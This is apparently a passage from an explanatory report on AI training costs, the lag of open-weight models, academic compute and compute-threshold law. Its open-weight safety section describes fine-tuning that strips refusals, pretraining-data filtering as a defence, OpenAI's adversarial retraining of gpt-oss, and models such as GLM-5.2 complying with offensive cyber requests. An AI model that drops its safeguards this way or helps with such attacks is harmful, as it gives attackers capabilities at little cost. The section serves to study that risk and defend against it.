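| Qwen2-1.5B | 2024 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 60.5 | $84,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 60.7 | 47.5 | 65.5 | $217,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 65.3 | 58.5 | 67.8 | $479,000 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2026 | 63.1 | 45.4 | 69.6 | No estimate |
| Puro-2B, shorter run | 2026 | 55.5 | 38.6 | 61.7 | $4,400 |
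| Puro-2B | 2026 | 57.8 | 43.5 | 63.0 | $6,900 |

Puro-2B scored about three points lower than Qwen2.5-1.5B, although it has a third more parameters. It scored 59.7% on grade-school word problems, against 67.7% for the Qwen model, and the two were almost level on the HumanEval programming test. Luo and colleagues say Puro-2B "approaches" Qwen2.5-1.5B, which seems fair. Both models are well behind Qwen3-1.7B.

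The shorter Puro-2B run is the better test of the efficiency trend because it matched Qwen2-1.5B. Qwen2-1.5B took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP by the same cost estimates, and the shorter run took 1.1 × 10²², or 5.9 times less. The two are about two years apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 2.4 a year, close to the 2.7 from Ho and colleagues. However, one pair of models cannot confirm a trend. Alibaba also had less reason to economise on training, because a small model trained on a huge amount of text is cheap for its users to run.

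In dollars, the gap is a factor of 19, from $84,000 to $4,400. Using less compute accounts for a factor of 5.9, and a lower price per unit of compute accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3, though that price needs a closer look.

### The assumed price, and what it excludes

Luo and colleagues estimate that an hour on an RTX 5090 costs $0.31. This is their own cost of hardware and electricity spread over five years, assuming every card is in use every hour. They say Nvidia's licence terms prevent a broad public rental market for the card, though some private providers charge similar prices. For the other chips they used public rental prices, such as $4.00 an hour for an H200 and $3.25 for an H100. So they compared an owner's cost with rental prices that cover the provider's profit and idle time.

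Treating both chips as owned removes most of the difference. Under the earlier assumptions for buying, an H100 costs $50,000 to install and $0.20 an hour to run, which comes to $1.34 an hour if it runs continuously for five years. One dollar then buys about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at its peak 16-bit speed, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ on the RTX 5090. The hardware saving of 2.8 times may therefore come mostly from owning a machine and keeping it busy.

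The run would cost more at market rents. The older and slower RTX 4090 had a median rent of $0.48 an hour in November 2026, so 22,514 hours would cost about $10,800. The same arithmetic in 16 bits on H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 11,800 hours and cost $46,000 at the median rent. That is nearly seven times the headline figure, though still a modest price for pretraining a useful model.

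The $6,891 also covers only the final run, and excludes data preparation, trial runs, failed runs, evaluation, storage, networking and pay. The runs for the cost curve alone would cost more than that. Luo and colleagues trained the second phase five times with random order, on 60 to 960 billion tokens, which comes to about 32,000 GPU-hours at the final run's speed. They trained the model from scratch, but chose its training text partly through experiments on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model.

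Another group could rerun the recipe, since the code, data and weights are public, but it might not match the speed. Nvidia's drivers stop gaming cards from exchanging data directly. The Tsinghua group used modified drivers to get round this within each server. It used a further modification between servers, but says the licence terms do not let it publish that one. An investment company also donated computing time, which let the group expand from 24 cards to 96.

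For a typical academic group, time is a bigger obstacle than money. A run of 22,514 GPU-hours would take four RTX 5090s about 235 days. They might finish in about 200, because the cards ran faster in the 24-card phase than in the 96-card phase, where they spent more time exchanging data. Either way, one run would take more than six months, with no allowance for mistakes.

### What changes for people who fine-tune

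People who fine-tune benefit from better pretraining without paying for it. Between Qwen2-1.5B in 2024 and Qwen3-1.7B in 2025, the mean score in the comparison rose by ten points. The same fine-tuning run costs about 13% more on the newer, slightly larger model, but it starts from a much better model. A pretraining group would have to use its own compute to gain those ten points.

A better release can also let a group use a smaller model. Dettmers and colleagues measured 63.4% on the MMLU exam for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023, while Qwen3-1.7B scores 65.5%. One multiple-choice exam is a crude comparison, and a newer model is more likely to have seen the questions in training, so the small model is probably less capable overall. Where it is good enough, using it would cut the cost of the 100-million-token LoRA job from about $72 to about $2, at 40% utilisation and November's median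 H100 price.

These improvements come in steps, because groups that fine-tune must wait for other organisations to release new open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. The estimated cost of pretraining Alibaba's small models rose from $84,000 to $479,000 over the same three generations, so much of the improvement that fine-tuners received for free came from Alibaba's extra spending, not from greater efficiency. If a developer stopped publishing weights, fine-tuners would get no further improvements from that developer, however fast algorithms improved.

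A new release is not always better for a given purpose. Qwen3.5-2B scored higher than Qwen3-1.7B on reasoning and knowledge but 13 points lower on mathematics and code. Some of that drop may come from how the tests extracted its answers. A mathematics group could keep using the older weights.

New releases can also make finished work obsolete. Later in the year s1 came out, a Qwen3 model a quarter of its size outscored it on AIME 2024. An adapter only works with the model it was trained on, so a group that wants to build on a newer model has to fine-tune again. In the small-project budget above, repeating the trial runs and the evaluation would cost about $1,900. The group can reuse its training examples and test questions, so in a project of several months they may deserve more care than any one adapter.

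## Do falling costs let small developers catch up?

Falling costs let small developers match what the leaders could do a few years earlier, but the leaders also get more for their money, so the gap does not necessarily close. In 2026, small developers could still work with models only months behind the best, mainly because large companies had trained those models and published the weights.

### The access effect and the performance effect

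Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions:

dollars → operations → performance

Cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms improve these conversions over time, with two results:

- **Access effect:** the cost of a fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
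- **Performance effect:** a fixed budget buys a better model each year, and this applies to the largest developers as well as the smallest.

Suppose a large company, a mid-sized firm and a university group each spend a constant amount every year, and some new capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. As costs fall, the company reaches that level first, then the firm, and finally the university. By then all three have the capability, but the company is still ahead because its newest model is far past that level.

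In this version of the argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. The largest developers have raised their budgets fastest and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap, but small developers can narrow it by downloading models that others trained.

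### A worked example

If efficiency triples every year and the price of compute stays the same, a capability that costs $1 million to train today will cost $1 million ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. The cost will fall to $5,000, about the price of renting four H100s for two weeks at November 2026 rates, when 3ᵗ = 200, which takes about 4.8 years.

The wait depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be about three years at the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Epoch AI estimates. It would be 6.6 years if efficiency tripled each year but rents also rose 35% a year, as H100 rents did in 2026.

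Meanwhile, larger developers use the same improvements to train better models. The table shows the gain in effective compute over two years, which is the growth in the budget multiplied by the ninefold gain in efficiency. All four developers start with $1 million.

| Yearly growth in budget | Budget after two years | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 9 times |
| 2.5 times | $6.25 million | 56 times |
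| 3 times | $9 million | 81 times |
| 4 times | $16 million | 144 times |

The developer with the fixed budget has made progress, but the one whose budget grows 2.5 times a year now has more than six times as much effective compute. The last two rows use actual growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These totals cover more than training, so training budgets may have grown faster or slower than the totals.

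This growth cannot last long, because two more years of it would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. Once the leaders' budgets level off, their lead will stop growing but remain.

### What would break the argument

The argument fails if extra compute stops producing useful gains. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A developer with 100 times as much money as a rival stays 20 points ahead, however cheap training becomes. If its budget grows 2.5-fold each year while the rival's stays fixed, its lead widens by about 4 points a year. But once the richer developer reaches the maximum score, a rival 20 points behind can catch up in a little over four years if efficiency triples annually.

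Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. Sharply diminishing returns would have a similar effect even without a maximum score, and a shortage of good training text might too.

Small developers have the best chance of catching up on narrow tasks where a model only has to be good enough, such as sorting documents. Their chances are worse where models compete directly, as in financial trading, where a slightly better model can take most of the profit. A leading developer may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because its model is built into software they already use.

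Secrecy helps leading developers stay ahead. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of those details for GPT-4 in 2023. Even published methods may help the leaders more, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up for the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. It casts doubt on the first because testing new methods itself takes a lot of compute and the richest companies can hire the best researchers. Copying can help smaller developers catch up quickly, though the leaders can also copy from everyone else. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's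 protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

Distillation probably does the most to help small developers catch up. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, but describes the evidence as patchy. Distillation is also less effective for very small models. DeepSeek's distilled models scored 72.6% on AIME with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Leading developers can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private.

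### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most systematic estimate of the lag comes from Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which it was level with the best model, open or closed. The average lag was four months.

That figure depends on a lenient definition of "level". The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Under this definition, greater uncertainty in the scores makes the lag look shorter. When the researchers instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

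The gap in points also suggests that open models are more than four months behind. They trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

Other measurements mostly give somewhat longer lags. The last two rows below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What was compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
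|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK government cybersecurity tests | Model from June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like an Anthropic model released four months earlier on short cybersecurity tasks and like one released seven months earlier on longer exercises. Earlier open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest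 closed American models.

All of these estimates may understate the gap in everyday use. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. Some of that difference may come from how the tests are run, since private tests often run open models through outside services that can degrade their performance.

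The lag also varies over time. By the measure in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took over a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

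The newest open models seem useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable tasks, but that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do much of the programming work that companies pay Anthropic for.

A lag of six to eight months is shorter than we would expect from the gap in compute alone. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 2.1 years to match the leader's current model. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would need 1.3 years. If distillation and copying reduced the tenfold gap to about threefold, the delay at the sixfold rate would be about eight months, close to the longer estimates. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that open-weight developers depend on the leaders' work as well as on cheaper training.

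### What runs on one gaming card

The best open-weight models are too large for most academic groups to run, let alone fine-tune. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on an index of several benchmarks, while OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, scored 52. The smaller Qwen model was still slightly behind on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scoring 71% to o1's 75%. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than others to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their true lag may be longer than these scores suggest.

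The same card also has enough memory to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, if the texts are short. A student with one gaming card can therefore adapt a model that would have been among the best in the world a year earlier, though they couldn't pretrain such a model on that card.

### Dependence on large companies

The developers of leading open-weight models are small only in comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. On H100s at 40% utilisation, this training would take about 4 million GPU-hours, or 116 years for a group with four H100s. It would cost $16 million at the median rental price in November 2026.

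Academic groups still study and adapt foundation models, but they have largely stopped building notable ones. Allen and Taufer report that industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Academics do still write most of the research papers on foundation models. Hao and colleagues collected 6,517 such papers from 2022 to 2024, including some that conferences rejected or authors withdrew, and about three quarters had a senior author at a university or similar institution.

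Small developers' access to good open-weight models depends on the business decisions of a few companies, and those decisions change. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". By April 2026, Meta was offering its new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, though it reportedly planned to release open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba, whose Qwen models appear in much of the research on cheap fine-tuning, has also kept the weights of some recent models private. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, partly in response to the success of DeepSeek's R1.

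A company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. But if all the large developers stopped releasing new ones, the lag would grow by about a month every month. Cheaper training would eventually help small developers replace the models they had. If efficiency tripled every year, the $16 million run would cost $5,000 after a little over seven years, but by then the leaders would be much further ahead.

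### Do researchers need more compute?

Researchers don't always name compute as their main problem. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States and received 410 complete responses, two thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. About 90% said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

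About half of respondents would first hire people if their budget doubled. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute. Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their compute needs had grown faster than their access. Those who used the most compute worried most about running short.

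These results deserve some caution in 2026. Most respondents answered in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and many worked on robotics or computer vision rather than language models. They made up less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the survey's contact lists. Perhaps most importantly, someone with four GPUs never seriously considers pretraining a large model, so they never formally reject the idea.

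Hao and colleagues found that a paper's citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs it used, but more strongly with the GPUs' combined speed. Papers that used more GPUs were also more likely to be accepted. The researchers caution that well-equipped institutions also have other advantages, such as reputation and contacts, and only about one paper in six states how many GPUs it used.

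Chen and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences by comparing language-processing papers on the same topic from the same year. Papers with ten times as much GPU capability ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations on average, equivalent to the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 54th. Adding GPU capability to their statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in citations.

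From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability had 84% to 90% of the total capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. More hardware seems to help a little, but most highly cited papers came from groups with less of it.

The two studies differ on which measure of hardware matters. Hao and colleagues found that total speed predicted citations better than the number of GPUs did, while Chen and colleagues found more consistent results for the number of GPUs than for how new they were. Neither study can show that extra hardware causes more citations. Both also include only research that people had the resources to do, so they provide little evidence of what academics would achieve with a hundred times as much compute.

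Compute is probably not the main constraint on publishing influential research or on fine-tuning a mid-sized model, where salaries usually cost far more than GPU time. It clearly limits who can pretrain a model that competes with the best, but small developers trying to do so would still have trouble hiring even if compute were cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, which few universities could match.

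### What public programmes supply

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers free computing time. The best-known American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the programme provides computing time, datasets, software, models and training, with contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 private organisations. It supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in its first two years. Allen and Taufer put the number of research teams and educators at about 900 after two and a half years.

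Most of the projects NSF highlights are specialised. One group trained a model to recognise crop pests from a dataset of 134 million captioned images. Another is developing a model to help plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a third tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Such projects can benefit from modest compute, and a university can do them without keeping up with OpenAI. But the number of teams does not show how much GPU time each one received, so it is hard to judge how far the programme relieves the shortage.

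Public spending is also small compared with private spending. Gelles and colleagues cite proposals for a national resource costing $2.25 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every three weeks. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version of NAIRR.

Free computing time does not automatically reach the groups with the fewest resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at universities in the top US tier for research activity made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the time, according to Allen and Taufer. This is partly because many researchers work at those universities, but applying for time and using it well also take experience and technical staff, which smaller institutions often lack. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising compute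 without addressing shortages of people and data could worsen inequality. The usage figures predate NAIRR, so the newer programme may reach a wider group.

Europe's main counterpart is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers and give researchers and companies time on them. Its AI Factories also offer technical help, especially to start-ups and small firms. Some countries, such as Switzerland, have large systems of their own.

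Where public computing capacity runs short, universities often turn to cloud credits and partnerships with technology companies. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, accepts that this support gives European researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but warns that it may steer research towards topics that suit the providers and make results harder to reproduce. He argues that universities need enough computing power of their own to test companies' claims without depending on those companies.

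## Can openly released models be kept safe when fine-tuning is cheap?

Further training can easily weaken a model's refusals, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They conclude that a practical defence can only make harmful retraining laborious enough to put people off. The value of a defence depends on how much work it adds and how dangerous the model would be without it.

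Developers of closed models can replace a version that proves unsafe. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not replace the copies people have already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which is now downloaded more than three million times a month.

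### Filtering the pretraining data

Fine-tuning draws heavily on what a model learned in pretraining, so one defence is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text, and removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons before training the others.

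The filter used a list of terms taken from 24,453 biology documents. The strongest version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining collection. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

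Reviewing the text took less than 1% as many FLOP as training the model, but filtering used a larger share of machine time. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while pretraining would take about 16,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. A developer needs to filter each collection of text only once, however many models it trains on the result.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. A model could score 46% without knowing the biology by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

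The team then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, while earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models also still lacked the harmful knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, one of the best of the older defences, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. A university group that fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove that kind of safeguard without noticing.

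Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general ability. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and medical genetics, and on tests of common sense and reading. But the filters also removed a lot of harmless science, and standard tests may not detect some of the effects.

Training on 305 million tokens is a small obstacle in absolute terms. The retraining test took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $180 at Nebius's October 2026 price. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bottleneck, since the datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good the data would have to be, so how much protection this gives is unknown.

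### What filtering leaves open

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies a document containing it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the document can also read it without a model.

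Filtering also does little about tendencies such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a rude tone almost anywhere. Cybersecurity is difficult to filter because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it, so a filter might remove both.

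Later work has tried to improve on the method:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This lost less useful knowledge and worked better on larger models, though a much more capable model might learn from the few examples that slip through.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered the text and also pushed the model away from the subject at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, relearning it then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.
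- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) outlines a way to concentrate the sensitive knowledge in a small group of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. The developer can keep the complete model for trusted users.

Other results are less encouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may be partly due to how the models' weights happened to be arranged, and not only to what the models had never learned. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that defences against harmful retraining weaken as training continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key evidence gap. Filtering is probably the most durable defence for specialised scientific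 knowledge, but the published tests used small models and harmless substitutes for the dangerous material.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss and reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They asked how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether that would exceed what people could already get elsewhere. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

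OpenAI trained internal versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in each field and never released them. It compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

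In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and no version beat o3.

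Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers agreed that even the retrained versions stayed below its High capability threshold.

The team probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because it did not retrain the rival open-weight models. It may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because it used small training sets and simple tools and did not restore the text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release, though it published its reasoning and the weaknesses of its method.

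OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology. Training on half of a large dataset may still give a model most of what it would learn from all of it, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of filtering out nearly everything on a subject, as *Deep Ignorance* tried to do.

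### Evaluations in 2026

Some newer open-weight models rarely refuse harmful requests, so it hardly matters whether their refusals would survive fine-tuning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with offensive cyber tasks when AISI and CAISI tested it together. It was more capable than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

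These models can also be cheap to run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Some developers now delay the release of weights. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai released them after testing with security partners it had vetted, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent problems, but the delay cannot change what people do with the weights after release.

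### Marginal risk

A model that refuses nothing is not necessarily dangerous, because people who want to do harm already have search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and older models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what these already make possible. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

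1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Work out how large that risk is without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier misuse research and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Earlier studies disagreed partly because they had covered different steps of the framework.

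Most evidence on the fourth step comes from tests, and a good test score does not mean an attack would succeed. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model was technically strong on self-contained tasks but solved none of the scenarios that required a long chain of dependent steps. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge used a model to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed the plans. Nobody carried them out, so the study could not measure the practical skill an attack would need.

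The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on some dangerous capability. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the score is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

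Recent progress in cybersecurity supports the objection. In the 2025 gpt-oss study, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 of a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the baseline for judging the next release has clearly risen. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release at a given time, but judging a series of releases requires a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a particular year, or a level of capability that no open-weight model should pass without stronger safeguards.

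### Benefits for safety research

Open weights also help the people who study these risks. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, is impossible without access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. A downloaded model stays the same, so other groups can repeat an experiment years later.

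Pretraining one model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $63,000 at November 2026's median H100 price, too much for most academic groups. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the filtered-out text, so other researchers can study filtering as a defence for the price of fine-tuning. The October 2026 paper that questioned their explanation examined those models.

### Adapting to capable models

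Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on what models can do become less effective as more developers can train them. They base this on the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues had documented. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered to match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

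A government can supervise a handful of large companies, but supervising thousands of small groups and eventually individuals would be impractical and intrusive. Some developers will also leave out safeguards, and others will have their models stolen. Restrictions also hinder legitimate uses, since a model that knows no virology cannot help students or vaccine researchers.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway, much as climate policy includes adapting to warming as well as cutting emissions. They divide the work into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid or a hospital's computers:

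- **Avoidance** makes such attacks harder or less attractive to attempt. Governments can agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, and improve their ability to detect intruders early.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and share information about attacks.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. Hospitals can install backup power, cities can practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the cost.

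A simple product shows how the three work together:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

If capable open-weight models double the number of attempts to cause harm, halving the chance that each succeeds brings expected harm back to where it was. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each success would cut expected harm to an eighth. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures for reducing harm as illustrations, without claiming that each would work or be worth the money.

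Societal adaptation doesn't require anyone to control the weights, so it still works after a release that proves to be a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for resilience to the risks of open-weight models, and says countries share an interest in managing those risks because the models cross borders.

Time is the main difficulty. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders have about that long to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Many organisations can update their software in that time, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or a power station probably takes longer.

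## How do laws treat fine-tuned models?

Several laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. This spares academics a lot of paperwork, but it also means the laws place few duties on someone who makes a downloaded model more dangerous with a few GPU-hours of training.

### Why lawmakers count training compute

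A government that wants to supervise the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large clusters are hard to hide because one with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts. A chip's owner can cut off a user's access, which is hard to do with a published algorithm because anyone can copy it. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, and a single manufacturer makes most advanced chips.

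These advantages apply mostly to hardware. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations that went into one model, which the developer normally calculates. Sastry and colleagues note that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is training there, and that finding that out would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines.

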